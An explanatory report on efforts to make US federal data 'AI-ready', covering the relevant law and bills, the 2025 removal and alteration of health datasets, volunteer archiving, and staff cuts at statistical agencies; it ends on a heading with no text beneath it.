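# Scientists and data stewards on AI-ready federal data after the 2025 dataset removals and staff cuts

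## What AI-ready federal data is and who wants it opened to AI developers

US federal agencies publish data on employment, trade, disease, weather and much else. AI-ready data is documented and formatted well enough that an AI system can find, read and interpret it correctly. In 2025 and 2026 the White House and members of Congress from both parties called for agencies to prepare their datasets for training AI models. In the same years agencies took some datasets offline, ended some collections and lost many of the people who maintain data. Many scientists, librarians and federal statisticians favour open data but doubt that agencies have the money and staff to prepare it. The removals also raise the question of whether the government is contradicting itself.

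Open government data is data that an agency publishes for anyone to use, in a format computers can read. Metadata explains what each column in a dataset means, how the agency collected the figures, and when anything changed. Curation means checking, documenting, formatting and maintaining a dataset so that others can use it. Data stewards are responsible for this work and may be agency data officers, statisticians, librarians or archivists. An agency can open a dataset with very little curation, for example by putting a spreadsheet online. A specialist who knows the survey can still use it or call the agency with questions, but an AI system answering a user's question may have only the file and any metadata that came with it.

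### From machine-readable to machine-understandable

In May 2025, the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology (FCSM), an interagency group of government statisticians, released a short paper, *AI-Ready Federal Statistical Data* (Hoppe, Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025). Hoppe and colleagues note that more Americans now get official statistics by asking a chatbot, which extracts figures from public datasets and combines them using different logic from an analyst's. Federal law already requires data to be machine-readable, meaning that a computer can process the file without human help or loss of meaning. Hoppe and colleagues want agencies to go further and provide "machine-understandable" data, which carries enough context for software to use the numbers correctly.

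The Department of Commerce had issued guidelines on AI-ready data that January, and the FCSM paper warns that agencies could treat the job as one of file formats and neglect what the data mean. Hoppe and colleagues single out the guideline on variable-level metadata, which means describing every column as well as the dataset as a whole. They want agencies to assess each data element in the three domains of FCSM's existing quality framework. Utility concerns whether the data suit the people who need them and are available to them in time. Objectivity concerns accuracy and freedom from bias. Integrity concerns whether the producer kept to scientific standards and protected the data from interference. An unemployment rate can be accurate and still fail on utility if a chatbot retrieves last year's figure for someone who asked about this month.

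A small invented example shows what is at stake in a single column. Suppose a health agency publishes this table of deaths:

| county | year | CDC | gender | deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 017 | 2023 | I21 | 1 | 22 |
| 017 | 2023 | I21 | 2 | 14 |
| 017 | 2023 | I21 | 9 | 3 |

The staff who made the table know that "CDC" is their shorthand for "cause-of-death code", and that I21 is the international code for a heart attack. Elsewhere "CDC" nearly always means the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, so a model could wrongly name the agency as the source of these rows. If 9 in the gender column means that nobody recorded an answer, a model could still present it as a third category, or leave it out and count 36 deaths in the county instead of 39. It is also unclear from the heading whether the column holds the sex on a death certificate or the gender that people gave in a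 survey. If a model compared this table with one that used the other definition, the comparison would be wrong even if the model copied every number correctly.

A computer can process the file without trouble. A few lines of metadata prevent the errors: the full name of each column, the coding scheme that I21 comes from, the meaning of 1, 2 and 9, the form the answers came from, and the date of any change to the question. Someone who knows the collection can write those lines quickly, but anyone else may have to guess some of the details.

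The FCSM paper is a proposal and has no results on how often chatbots make such mistakes with federal data or how much improving the metadata would help. Hoppe and colleagues suggest that agencies first test a range of chatbots by asking for figures such as a recent unemployment rate or a population count, and record the sources and errors. Agencies would then improve one or two high-value data products and test again. They would also change the application programming interface (API), the channel through which one program requests data from another, as part of this work, so that each reply includes units, definitions and the time of the last update. The paper also recommends trying the model context protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting AI assistants to data sources.

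### What the law already requires

The law already requires much of this. The OPEN Government Data Act, which became law in January 2019 as part of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act, makes federal data open by default. Each agency must have a chief data officer (CDO) to manage its data and must keep a comprehensive inventory of that data. The inventories feed Data.gov, the public catalogue that the General Services Administration (GSA) runs.

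Shalanda Young, then director of the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), issued the detailed instructions on 15 January 2025, six years after the Act became law and in the last week of the Biden administration. Her memorandum M-25-05, *Phase 2 Implementation of the Foundations for Evidence-Based Policymaking Act of 2018* (2025), repeats the statutory test for an "open Government data asset": the data must be machine-readable, available in an open format, free of restrictions that would impede reuse (intellectual property rights aside) and based on an open standard. A scanned table in a PDF fails this test. The inventory entry must also include the names and definitions of all variables, so an agency that left its "CDC" column undefined would fall short.

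Young also left agencies considerable discretion. They may delay converting a dataset when the cost would exceed the benefit, and they must weigh privacy, including what Young calls the mosaic effect, the risk that harmless-looking data will identify someone once combined with other sources. Where the balance is in doubt, "openness should prevail". Agencies choose which public data to review first and may consider, among other criteria, whether the data help to develop or test an AI system. Two smaller provisions are relevant to the 2025 removals. Agencies must give adequate notice before they substantially modify or terminate a significant information product, and they should not use limits on API traffic to keep out people archiving data.

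Data.gov links to files on the agencies' own sites and stores none of the data itself. *OMB Releases OPEN Government Data Act Guidance*, a neutral Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress dated 4 February 2025, raised the possibility that data could disappear from public view as those sites change between administrations.

The inventories also need a common format. Since 1 May 2026 that has been DCAT-US 3.0, according to *DCAT-US Schema 3.0 Is Published!*, a notice on the federal councils' website. It is the US version of an international vocabulary for data catalogues and replaces a standard from 2014. According to the official reference, *DCAT-US Schema v3.0*, agencies can now describe an API in its own right, link the yearly editions of a survey as one series, and record measurements of data quality in a structured way. M-25-05 gave agencies until 30 September 2026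 to adopt the new format, but the *DCAT-US 3 Schedule, Maintenance, and Release Plan* (2026) does not schedule support in Data.gov's own inventory tool until the winter.

The new standard would not by itself ensure that the "CDC" column is defined. The field guide to *DCAT-US Schema v3.0* lists only four mandatory fields for a dataset: title, description, contact point and identifier. GSA made even the publisher's name optional on 27 May 2026. An entry with those four fields filled in can pass the automatic check even if none of the dataset's columns are defined. The Act and the memo require column definitions, but no validator enforces that requirement.

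### The calls from the White House and Congress

In a passage of its July 2025 AI Action Plan headed "Build World-Class Scientific Datasets", the Trump administration describes high-quality data as a national strategic asset and warns that other countries have raced ahead in amassing scientific data. It wants the United States to create the world's largest and best AI-ready scientific datasets while protecting privacy and civil liberties (AGORA's copy of the *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025). The recommended actions are narrower, starting with a federal science committee that would propose minimum quality standards for data used in training. OMB would issue overdue rules on access to confidential statistical data. The National Science Foundation (NSF) and the Department of Energy would build secure computing environments for approved users to work with restricted data, and a new online portal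 would direct people to such uses. The government would also explore sequencing the genomes of living things on federal lands.

Most of these actions concern new scientific data or controlled access to restricted data. Little in the passage would improve the documentation of the ordinary tables that agencies already publish, and it specifies no funding amount. Zhang (2025), in *Trump Plan Highlights AI for Science*, compared the plan with the administration's budget request, which would have added AI funding in many NSF directorates while cutting the same directorates by 40% to 75%.

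The next call, which covered federal data in general, came from the White House on 20 March 2026. Its *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a list of recommendations to Congress, includes one sentence asking lawmakers to "provide resources" so that industry and academia can get federal datasets in AI-ready formats for training. The request implies that the work costs money, but the White House did not specify how much or for which agencies.

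Senators Ted Budd, a Republican, and Andy Kim, a Democrat, had introduced S. 4098, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence-Ready Data Act* (2026), four days earlier. The bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) one year from enactment to publish standards for making open government data AI-ready, after at least 60 days of public comment. The president, acting through the White House science office, would then have to order every federal agency to adopt them. The needs of AI developers and the public comments would determine what "AI-ready" means. As far as practicable, data would have to be downloadable, accurate on the day of publication, readable by both people and machines, and protective of privacy. A separate section would have the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration make sure its data can support AI in operational weather forecasting.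 The bill authorises no money for this work.

The House bill, H.R. 9341, would require less. Brian Babin, the Republican who chairs the House Science Committee, introduced it with the Democrat Zoe Lofgren on 18 June 2026. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI-Ready Federal Data Guidelines Act* (2026), NIST would write voluntary guidelines for agencies, with no deadline, on formatting, labelling, quality checks, metadata, upkeep and automated access. NIST could also run up to two pilot programmes at a time, each for no more than a year, with priority for fields such as biotechnology. Any pilot would have to identify the resource problems that agencies would face in applying and maintaining the guidelines, so the sponsors evidently expect some.

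H.R. 9341 also authorises no money, and subsection (d) bars the NIST director from transferring or reprogramming funds from any other NIST programme, project or office to carry out the work. Unless Congress made a separate appropriation, NIST could probably fund only a modest effort. The House Science Committee approved the bill 29 to 0 on 25 June. The only amendment on the committee's record for the bill requires the guidelines to fit existing privacy law and does not affect the funding bar.

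Neither bill appears to have had a floor vote by early December 2026. In September, PolicySoup's bill-tracking page, *Artificial Intelligence-Ready Data Act* (2026), still listed the Senate bill in the Commerce Committee. The two bills offer standards and guidelines but none of the resources the White House had asked Congress for.

### The supporters' case

In the House Science Committee's *Chairman Babin Applauds Committee Passage of Bipartisan AI Legislation*, Babin argues that better and more accessible federal data would support American AI companies and US competitiveness. Supporters outside Congress focus more on the people who ask AI systems questions. USAFacts, a nonprofit that publishes government statistics for the general public, welcomed the March framework because, it said, Americans increasingly rely on AI tools for facts. It argues that if federal data were AI-ready, people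 could ask about a policy issue and consistently get government figures in context, with an accurate citation. USAFacts worked with the Commerce Department on its AI data guidelines in 2024, under the previous administration, and treats AI-ready data as a bipartisan cause.

The Data Foundation (2025), a nonpartisan think tank in Washington, applauded the AI Action Plan within two days of its release. It linked the plan to existing law and policy, namely the OPEN Government Data Act and M-25-05, and to the CDOs, who have spent years building the expertise the plan needs. Its president, Nick Hart, said that fuller compliance with "open by default" would itself support AI-ready datasets, and that CDOs should have the resources to deliver. In *From Card Catalogs to AI*, published a year later, two of the foundation's senior fellows, Kim and Marcum (2026), compare metadata to the cards in an old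 library catalogue, which showed readers where to find the annual trade statistics on the shelves. Search engines and AI tools need the same consistent description to find the right federal table, and without it their answers may miss important evidence. Kim and Marcum call the necessary investment modest, point out that Congress has never made a specific appropriation for the Act, and ask it to do so. They also note that data is central to the administration's own priorities, including the Genesis Mission, its programme for AI in science.

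These arguments involve two uses of data, training and lookup. The White House framework and both bills are chiefly about training, in which a developer feeds a model large amounts of data ahead of time. In lookup, a chatbot retrieves data when it answers a question, as it must to give this month's unemployment rate, however well it was trained. Better metadata helps with both, but accurate, cited answers depend mostly on lookup, and supporters have a working example of that.

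FRED is the free economic database of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in use since 1991. Campbell (2026) reported in *Fed adapting data tools for AI bots* that on 1 October 2026 Federal Reserve Governor Christopher Waller announced a protocol meant to ensure that AI agents interpret and source its data accurately. Three days later, the St. Louis Fed published *Connect your AI assistant to FRED* (2026), which describes an MCP connector, the kind of link the FCSM paper had recommended trying. The connector lets an assistant such as Claude or ChatGPT search for a data series, inspect its metadata and methodology notes, fetch the figures for chosen dates, produce a download link and draw a FRED graph. When someone asks about consumer price inflation, the assistant can request that the underlying index be converted to a year-over-year change. In *The Fed's 35-year open data bet is a model*,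 Hart (2026) writes that half of FRED's "friends" are now computers and recommends its approach as a model for every agency that publishes data.

The FRED connector is a good example, but probably an easy one. A FRED series is mostly one number per date, so it is much simpler to describe than a health survey with hundreds of coded columns. The St. Louis Fed announced the connector without any measurements of how much it improves answers. The Federal Reserve also funds itself, while most agencies depend on yearly appropriations from Congress. But FRED takes many of its best-known series from those agencies, including the unemployment rate and the consumer price index from the Bureau of Labor Statistics. If an agency stops collecting a series, the connector can supply only the old figures.

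## What was removed in 2025, what came back and what volunteers saved

On 31 January 2025, eleven days after President Trump's second inauguration, federal health agencies took many of their best-known datasets offline. Most of the data later came back, though some of it had changed. Agencies have also ended a few dozen data collections since then, which leaves volunteers with no new data from them to copy.

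### The takedown

On his first day in office, Trump signed Executive Order 14168, which recognises only two sexes and instructs agencies to remove statements that "promote or otherwise inculcate gender ideology". On 29 January, the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets civil service personnel policy, issued a memo giving agencies until 5 pm on 31 January to take down websites and other public material that promoted "gender ideology" and to replace "gender" with "sex" in their forms. KFF, a health policy organisation, noted in *A Look at Federal Health Data Taken Offline* (2025) that neither the executive orders nor OPM's memos specifically mentioned datasets. Agency staff therefore had two days to decide which data the instructions covered.

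The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) took down its entire public data portal, data.cdc.gov. It was back over the weekend with a yellow banner about changes to comply with the president's orders, according to an Associated Press story in The Independent, *Trump administration's data deletions set off 'a mad scramble,' researcher says* (2025). The Youth Risk Behavior Survey, which has tracked smoking, drug use, diet and other habits among high school students since 1990, returned without documentation and with at least one gender column missing.

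KFF found a similar gap in the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, a health survey about 40 years old with samples in every state. By 2 February its data files were online again and appeared intact, including the question on gender identity, but the questionnaires and the codebooks, which explain what each variable and code means, were still missing. Without codebooks, the files were machine-readable but far from the "machine-understandable" data that the FCSM statisticians asked for in May.

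MPR News reported on 6 February 2025 that the CDC's database of HIV and other infections had reappeared but the Social Vulnerability Index had not yet returned (*Some federal health websites restored, others still down, after data purge*). Emergency planners use the index, which combines census figures, to identify the communities likely to need the most help in a disaster.

A CDC spokesperson told reporters that all the changes followed OPM's guidance and Trump's orders on gender and on diversity programmes. The agency did not explain individual removals. Its advisory committee wrote to the acting director to ask for reasons and had received no answer when MPR News published its story. A few losses had a different cause. The administration was closing the US Agency for International Development (USAID), and when the agency's website went offline, users lost access to the Demographic and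 Health Surveys, which cover more than 90 countries.

### The doctors' lawsuit

Doctors for America, an advocacy group of physicians, sued OPM, the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and two HHS agencies, the CDC and the Food and Drug Administration, on 4 February. It relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids agencies to act arbitrarily, and the Paperwork Reduction Act, which requires them to give notice, a duty that Young had repeated in memo M-25-05 three weeks earlier.

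In *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management* (2025), the group had to show that the removals harmed its members. One member, Stephanie Liou, treats students at a Chicago high school and could no longer consult the CDC pages she would have used to deal with a chlamydia outbreak there. The government argued that running a website is not the kind of "agency action" a court can review, and that the removals might not be final, since some pages were already back. Judge John D. Bates thought these arguments had substance but rejected them. On 11 February he ordered the agencies to restore every page and dataset on the plaintiffs' list to its 30 January version by 11:59 that night.

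The agencies reported in the parties' *Joint Status Report* (2025) that they had met the deadline. They also added disclaimers calling the content of restored pages "extremely inaccurate". Bates later held that the plaintiffs lacked standing to challenge those disclaimers, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of *Doctors for America v. Office of Personnel Management*.

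The plaintiffs won most of the case in July. Bates found that OPM had exceeded its authority, and that both its memo and the HHS guidance implementing it were arbitrary because staff had two days' notice or less and no detailed reasons. He wrote that the government is "free to say what it wants" but has to follow the procedures Congress has set (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *Trump Barred From Removing Health Agencies' Webpages, Data*). His order cancelled both documents (U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, 2025). It also required the HHS agencies to restore the pages and datasets that the plaintiffs relied on, and to undo any substantial changes made because of the memo.

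The plaintiffs listed 222 web pages. The government did not appeal, and it filed its final compliance report on 12 December 2025. The remedy did not cover HHS data that the plaintiffs had left off their list, or anything at departments outside HHS, such as Veterans Affairs.

### What came back, and in what condition

Janet Freilich, a law professor at Boston University, and two colleagues found that the CDC removed 203 datasets between 21 January and 11 February 2025, reducing its online total by 13%, from 1,519 to 1,316 (*Disappearing Data at the U.S. Federal Government*, Freilich, Price and Kesselheim, *New England Journal of Medicine*, 2025). According to Public Health Post's *Why Is Federal Health Data Disappearing?* (2025), they took the CDC portal as it stood on 1 January as their baseline, tracked it through March, and used the Internet Archive to check data published before 2025.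 That article attributes the 203 removals to the CDC and HHS together, but the paper attributes them to the CDC alone.

The 203 is a measure of how far the portal had shrunk after three weeks. It does not show how many datasets stayed offline. By October 2025 most of the datasets that went dark in January had returned, wrote Denice Ross, who was US chief data scientist under President Biden, in *In Remembrance of Dearly Departed Federal Datasets* (Ross, 2025). The team behind dataindex.us, a project that monitors federal data, came to the same view the following summer in the Federation of American Scientists' *How Do We Track Terminations of Federal Data?*. Five cases from these sources show how much "came back" can cover:

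| Dataset | What happened | Later status |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CDC AtlasPlus (HIV, hepatitis and other infections) | Offline at the end of January 2025 | Back by 6 February |
| Heart disease deaths by county | Offline from 31 January | Back on 10 February, with "gender" changed to "sex" |
| Social Vulnerability Index | Offline from 31 January | Back after the court order of 11 February, but no longer updated |
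| Household Pulse Survey | Lost its gender identity fields | Fields back in the historical data by May 2026, but absent from new surveys |
| Pregnancy Risk Assessment Monitoring System | Researchers reportedly lost access | Collection continues, without federal publication or standard national weights |

The heart disease table is an example of alteration, which Freilich later studied with Aaron Kesselheim of Harvard Medical School. *Data manipulation within the US Federal Government* (Freilich and Kesselheim, 2025), published in *The Lancet* that July, begins with a Veterans Affairs dataset on health-care use in 2021. The file had not changed since its publication in 2022. On 5 March 2025 the department renamed its "gender" column "sex" and made the same change to the title and description, but the change log was still empty on 1 May.

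Freilich and Kesselheim compared 232 datasets from HHS, the CDC and Veterans Affairs with archived copies, using Microsoft Word's comparison tool. The agencies had substantially altered 114 of them (49%), according to a passage Mather (2025) posted in *July 3 Article in the Lancet*, on a forum for federal data users. In 106 of the 114, "gender" had been changed to "sex". Only 15 of the altered datasets carried any indication of the change. In 89 cases the agency had altered the classification of the data itself, such as a column heading, and in the other 25 it had altered tags or descriptive text.

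*Government health datasets were altered without documentation, Lancet study shows* (The Journalist's Resource, 2025) reports that in a quarter of the altered datasets, the new wording made the description more consistent, because the agency had been using both words for the same data. But 72% of the changes came in March, well after the court had ordered the first restorations. Many federal datasets have no archived copy for comparison, so the 49% may not hold for federal data in general. The researchers looked only at words, so their results don't show whether anyone changed the numbers.

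The new heading suits a column taken from death certificates but is wrong for one taken from a survey question about gender identity. A reader who has only the current file and an empty change log cannot tell which kind of edit took place.

*Still funded, no longer counted* (2026) examines the public summaries of research awards that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewed in 2025. Some projects kept their funding, but their summaries no longer named the population under study, and NIH's annual list then stopped counting them as minority health research. In most of these cases, the edit also rewrote the project's stated aims, so the new summary on its own no longer met the category's definition. Anyone adding up the list would see a drop in minority health research that partly reflects these edits.

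A dataset can also stay online but stop receiving updates. In January 2026, Jacobs, Booth, Brewer and Freilich wrote about unexplained pauses in CDC surveillance. According to AJMC (2026), they want every federal database to show whether it is current, why any updates are paused and when the next update is expected.

### Why the counts differ

News reports have often said that 3,000 datasets were removed. According to the Federation of American Scientists article, that figure generally comes from the counter on Data.gov, which fell by roughly that much in the administration's first weeks. Good Morning America's *Why it matters that Trump is deleting government data* put the site's total at nearly 308,000 datasets on 19 January and around 305,500 three days later, with a partial recovery in early February.

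The Data.gov counter is a poor measure of loss because the catalogue updates from agencies' inventories almost daily, and the total changes whenever an agency reorganises its list. Chris Marcum, who helped lead the work on M-25-05 at OMB, told Harvard's Library Innovation Lab in an interview (2026) that if an agency grouped five datasets into one collection, the old counter dropped by four even though no data had been removed. The latest version of Data.gov counts the five separately. The lab saw the total rise by 6,000 in one month of early 2025 and fall by 2,000 in the next. The total can also stay the same when data is lost, as many USAID entries remained in the catalogue after their links had stopped working.

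Marcum attempted a more careful audit in *The Integrity of Public Access to Federal Data* (Marcum, 2026). According to the Data Rescue Project's *Understanding Federal Data Loss and Future Directions*, Marcum estimates that about 3,000 to 4,000 datasets were removed from public access. Volunteers hold copies of some, and the status of others is unknown. Ross's estimate that agencies had "truly axed" perhaps dozens is far lower, but Marcum and Ross were counting different things. A collection can continue after the public loses access to its files, and a single large survey's files can appear on Data.gov as hundreds of datasets.

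The dataindex.us team's Federal Data Terminations Tracker covers collections that an agency has ended, and derived products, such as indices, that outsiders could not easily rebuild or that would lose their purpose without government backing. The team also records the removal of substantive variables from datasets that continue. It counts whole products, so the 350 Producer Price Index series that the Bureau of Labor Statistics dropped are one entry. The team requires primary evidence for each entry, such as an agency notice or a regulatory filing, and does not count data that went offline and came back.

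By these rules, agencies had ended 28 products as of July 2026. Hundreds of continuing datasets had lost variables. Nielsen Garcia (2026) later analyzed the tracker in *Disaggregating federal dataset terminations from data-element removals* and counted 38 terminations, including two proposals that were not yet final, and 337 removals of data elements. He classified about three-quarters of the element removals as deletions of gender items, using software he had checked against only a small hand-coded sample.

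Nielsen Garcia objects to adding the two totals together, as some news coverage had done, because the sum makes health look like the area most affected. Health surveys lost the most variables because they ask the most demographic questions, but ten of the outright terminations were in education and four in health. Most terminations ended a recurring series whose earlier data is still available. Of the 21 such series with a known starting date, 13 had run for at least 20 years.

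Some entries on the dataindex.us list are debatable, because agencies retire data under every administration. The Department of Agriculture ended its Mink Survey in 2025 as no longer necessary, and the mink industry has been shrinking. The dataindex.us team included the survey anyway because COVID had spread between animals and people on mink farms. The department also ended the Current Population Survey's food security supplement, calling the supplement "redundant".

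Agencies did not always announce what they had ended. They must invite public comment before changing a survey, but usually not before ending one, and they typically have no such duty for satellite and sensor data. According to the Data Rescue Project's summary, Marcum concludes that most of the cuts were probably legal under the Paperwork Reduction Act. That is compatible with the July ruling, which concerned how OPM and HHS ordered existing pages to be taken down.

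### How volunteers copy a dataset

The Data Rescue Project is a clearinghouse that several data organisations and members of the Data Curation Network, a group of data curators, run together. Rescuing a single dataset usually goes like this:

1. A volunteer picks a dataset that looks at risk, perhaps because the agency has ended the collection or the subject is controversial, and checks whether someone else has already copied it.
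2. The volunteer downloads the data files together with the codebook, questionnaire and methodology notes, and records the original web address and the date.
3. The volunteer uploads everything to a repository such as DataLumos, with a description that lets other people find it. DataLumos is a crowdsourced archive for federal data hosted by ICPSR, a consortium of more than 800 academic institutions and research organisations.
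4. The volunteer logs the copy in the project's public tracker, with a link to its new location.

The second step matters most for later use. When the Youth Risk Behavior Survey data came back that February, researchers still didn't have the codebook. Anyone who had saved only the data files would have had the same problem.

Other groups copy data in bulk. The Library Innovation Lab has archived more than 311,000 datasets from Data.gov, almost 18 terabytes, and added a search page in October 2025. That is about as many datasets as the catalogue listed when Trump took office. But Marcum estimates that agencies probably hold around ten times the 500,000 or so datasets that Data.gov now lists, and an archive of the catalogue cannot include datasets that agencies never listed there. The archive also has the catalogue's broken links and thin descriptions.

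The Internet Archive holds a set of CDC datasets that volunteers uploaded before 28 January 2025, three days before the takedown. Thimons (2025), in *Tidy Tuesday*, analysed the metadata of 1,257 CDC datasets archived before the takedown. These appear to be the same collection and, if so, it covered more than four-fifths of the 1,519 datasets that Freilich and her colleagues counted on the portal. A separate team, which archives government websites at every change of administration, had been working since January 2024 and told 404 Media that it had gathered hundreds of terabytes.

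Even with this head start, the volunteers did not finish in time. On 31 January itself, Jonathan Gilmour, a data scientist at Harvard's school of public health, helped organise a "datathon" to save health data. He told reporters the following week that his group had preserved some tools and datasets but did not yet know how many of the removed web pages it had captured.

### What a copy cannot do

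A copy includes only the data available on the day it was made. That may be enough for a historical table, and a fixed copy also lets researchers check whether the live file has changed. Freilich and Kesselheim could detect the alterations only because the Internet Archive had kept the earlier versions. But a copy lacks any revisions and corrections the agency makes later, as well as new data from subsequent years.

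Even the most successful rescues are hard to keep up to date. Volunteers and nonprofits have rebuilt several tools that agencies took down, including EJScreen, the Environmental Protection Agency's map of pollution and the communities exposed to it. They could do this because the underlying data was still public. But the tools still depend on federal data, and Ross warns that without new figures they will turn into "the walking dead".

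Continuing to produce a dataset is expensive. When the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration stopped publishing its database of billion-dollar weather disasters, the nonprofit Climate Central hired the researcher who had run it and rebuilt the model. The contractor that ran the Demographic and Health Surveys has found outside funding to continue. Few datasets will attract that kind of support, and for some it would not help. For example, the National Law Enforcement Accountability Database held misconduct records from federal agencies, and no private group can compel those agencies to hand them over.

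Volunteers also could not copy confidential records, such as the individual answers summarised in many official economic reports. Researchers need clearance to use these files, often through a secure federal data centre. Researchers who already have restricted data can also face delays. Ciocca Eller, a Harvard researcher, obtained a restricted dataset from the National Center for Education Statistics before the 2025 layoffs there, but needs the agency's clearance before presenting any results. According to the Harvard Faculty of Arts and Sciences, that process has stalled for lack of staff.

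## The argument that agencies lack the money and staff to make data AI-ready

The stalled clearance at the National Center for Education Statistics (NCES) is a small example of a wider shortage. The argument from that shortage runs as follows:

1. Making a dataset AI-ready takes skilled curation.
2. Skilled curation takes people who know that particular dataset.
3. Agencies have lost many of those people since January 2025.
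4. If Congress or the White House orders the work without paying for it, agencies will therefore miss the target or meet it with poor data.

The American Statistical Association (ASA), a professional society, has gathered detailed evidence on staffing. In *The Nation's Data at Risk*, its project team (Bowen, Citro and colleagues, 2025) recommends that statistical agencies make their data AI-ready, with thorough metadata, APIs and readily available measures of quality such as response rates. But the recommendation begins "As budget and staffing allow", and much of the report explains why agencies lack the money and staff to do this.

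### Why curation depends on people who know the data

Some of the work needs no special knowledge of the dataset. Any competent programmer can turn a scanned table into an open format, and almost anyone can fill in a title and a contact address. It is harder to find out what the 9 means in the invented table of deaths, or whether the agency changed the question in an earlier year. A newcomer can find the answer if it is in the codebook. Otherwise, the only source may be the memory of someone who worked on the collection. The damage to a dataset when its staff leave therefore depends on how much they wrote down, which varies a lot.

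Physics Today's *Scientists scramble to save threatened federal research databases* (2025) describes the situation, as of mid-2025, of two scientific databases that lost their federal maintainers that year. One, the Atomic Spectra Database at NIST, holds reference data on the light that atoms and ions emit and absorb. Astronomers, chip makers and medical specialists use it, and it received about 70,000 search requests a month. Six technical staff ran it. In March 2025 their leader, Yuri Ralchenko, announced that NIST was closing the group ahead of possible layoffs. Almost 5,600 people signed a petition, and the University of Maryland agreed to employ the team at a NASA centre nearby. NIST would keep the database online but stop updating it, while the team planned to release its own copy by the end of the year. Ralchenko expected it to take a year and a half to fully resume the laboratory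 work that supplies some of the data.

The entries in this database are "critically evaluated", meaning specialists have judged which measurements to trust. Someone with the same training must assess each new measurement.

The other database was a National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) index of sediment cores, the cylinders of mud that researchers drill from sea and lake beds to study past climates. It let researchers search the holdings of nearly 30 repositories around the world without contacting each one. In April, NOAA warned users that it would remove the index within weeks. About two weeks after an emergency video call, a Columbia University sample registry funded by the National Science Foundation agreed to host it. The registry began copying the frozen index but listed its plans for adding new cores as "TBD".

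Someone could probably make either database AI-ready as it stood in 2025, because the descriptions already existed. The loss would show up later, when an AI assistant gave a superseded value or missed a newly drilled core. Both databases also had unusually devoted users, and few survey teams could expect 5,600 signatures.

### How many people left

The ASA team's first staffing figures were rough because agencies had published little about current staffing, so Bowen and colleagues relied on media reports, staff directories and people who had recently left. Better data became available in 2026, when OPM launched a website with monthly payroll counts and the president's budget request listed positions at several agencies. *2026 Midyear Update* (Pierson, Bowen and colleagues, 2026) uses these sources to compare staffing in fiscal years 2024 and 2026 at 11 of the 13 principal statistical agencies.

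| Statistical agency | Staff, 2024 | Staff, 2026 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| National Center for Education Statistics | about 100 | 12 | −88% |
| Social Security research and statistics office | 70 | 22 | −69% |
| National Agricultural Statistics Service | 800 | 484 | −40% |
| Bureau of Transportation Statistics | 75 | 48 | −36% |
| Energy Information Administration | 371 | 246 | −34% |
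| Economic Research Service | 290 | 193 | −33% |
| Bureau of Economic Analysis | 473 | 374 | −21% |
| Bureau of Labor Statistics | 2,321 | 1,846 | −20% |
| Census Bureau | 13,232 | 10,683 | −19% |
| National Center for Health Statistics | 451 | 368 | −18% |
| Bureau of Justice Statistics | not given | not given | −14% |

The transportation and energy figures are full-time equivalents from budget documents, and most of the others are counts of people. Most of the December estimates were close to or below these percentages, so the early reports were not exaggerated. The administration had dismissed recent hires still on probation, laid off staff at some agencies, ended remote work and offered buyouts.

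These totals include economists, field interviewers and managers, so they do not show how many data stewards left. The evidence on data stewards is anecdotal. Barry Johnson, a former director of the tax agency's Statistics of Income division, said the division had lost several new data scientists who were leading its modernisation. Bowen and colleagues add that the Energy Information Administration lost skilled technology staff when remote work ended, and that many senior people across the statistical system took early retirement. In July 2026, 12 of the 36 leadership posts at the Bureau of Labor Statistics were vacant, and only 6 of the 13 statistical agencies had a permanent head.

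According to Bowen and colleagues, many agencies now assign all available staff to the next critical publication. These agencies have cut reports and tables to protect data collection, which makes the data harder to use for all but the most advanced users. Improving metadata for AI systems has no monthly deadline, so agencies would probably give it low priority too.

Most agencies apart from NCES still release their main products regularly. Seven were hiring again by mid-2026, although Crosby and Pierson (2026) write in *New Report Documents Continued Staffing, Leadership Strains at Federal Statistical Agencies* that many had only a handful of openings at most. Some also took on new work. The Energy Information Administration lost a third of its staff and cancelled several reports, yet it was on track to finish 25 pilot studies by the end of September. The Bureau of Economic Analysis stopped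 producing its regular accounts of tourism, the arts, small business and the marine economy in February 2026, but had launched two new data tools by the end of June. Agencies that have shrunk can evidently still start projects that their leaders want. They could do the same for AI-ready data, but they would probably have to cut other work.

### What the chief data officers reported

Much federal data sits outside the statistical agencies. The Data Foundation and Deloitte survey chief data officers (CDOs) across the government every year, and 189 CDOs and other data leaders responded in 2025, according to Nextgov's *Agency data leads worry about staff capacity to tackle statutory requirements*. About 40% said they had lost six or more employees that year. Nearly 60% of CDOs had five or fewer staff, and the share with 11 or more had fallen from 28% to 14%. *Navigating Transition and Change*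 (Darris, 2026) reports that a third had no contractors, up from 16% a year earlier.

A survey like this is better evidence of what its respondents experienced than of conditions across the whole government. The organisers emailed a web questionnaire in September and December 2025 and followed up with people who had not replied, but the Data Foundation's *New Federal CDO Survey Reveals How Data Leaders are Navigating a Year* (2026) gives no response rate. People who had already left could not describe their old offices, and those most worried about staffing may have been more willing to answer. "Six or more" could also mean most of one team and a small part of another, because it is a number of people rather than a share of the office.

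Published figures differ on the share of CDOs with five or fewer staff. The Data Foundation's press release puts it at 48%, while both Darris and Deloitte's *The 2025 Federal CDO Survey* give 57%. The 2024 figure is 36% in some accounts and 40% in another. All of them show an increase, but its size is uncertain.

The CDO Council, the official body for these officers, had more trouble getting replies to its own survey. *2025 CDO Council Survey Results*, by Adams and Hall, reports answers from only 29 agencies, out of about 100 CDOs in total. The number of responses had fallen from 42 to 30 in a year. Understaffed offices may well be less likely to reply.

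Of the CDOs who answered the Data Foundation's survey, 61% called themselves "very" or "completely" successful in their mission, up from 43% in 2024. Nick Hart, the foundation's president, told Nextgov that an office of five or fewer may still be larger than many were in the survey's earlier years, because the role is so new. But CDOs' ratings of their own success don't measure the quality of their metadata. The share of CDOs who engage with the general public at least monthly fell from 40% to 28%, so fewer of them will hear from outsiders that a column makes no sense.

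### Money and staff are separate shortages

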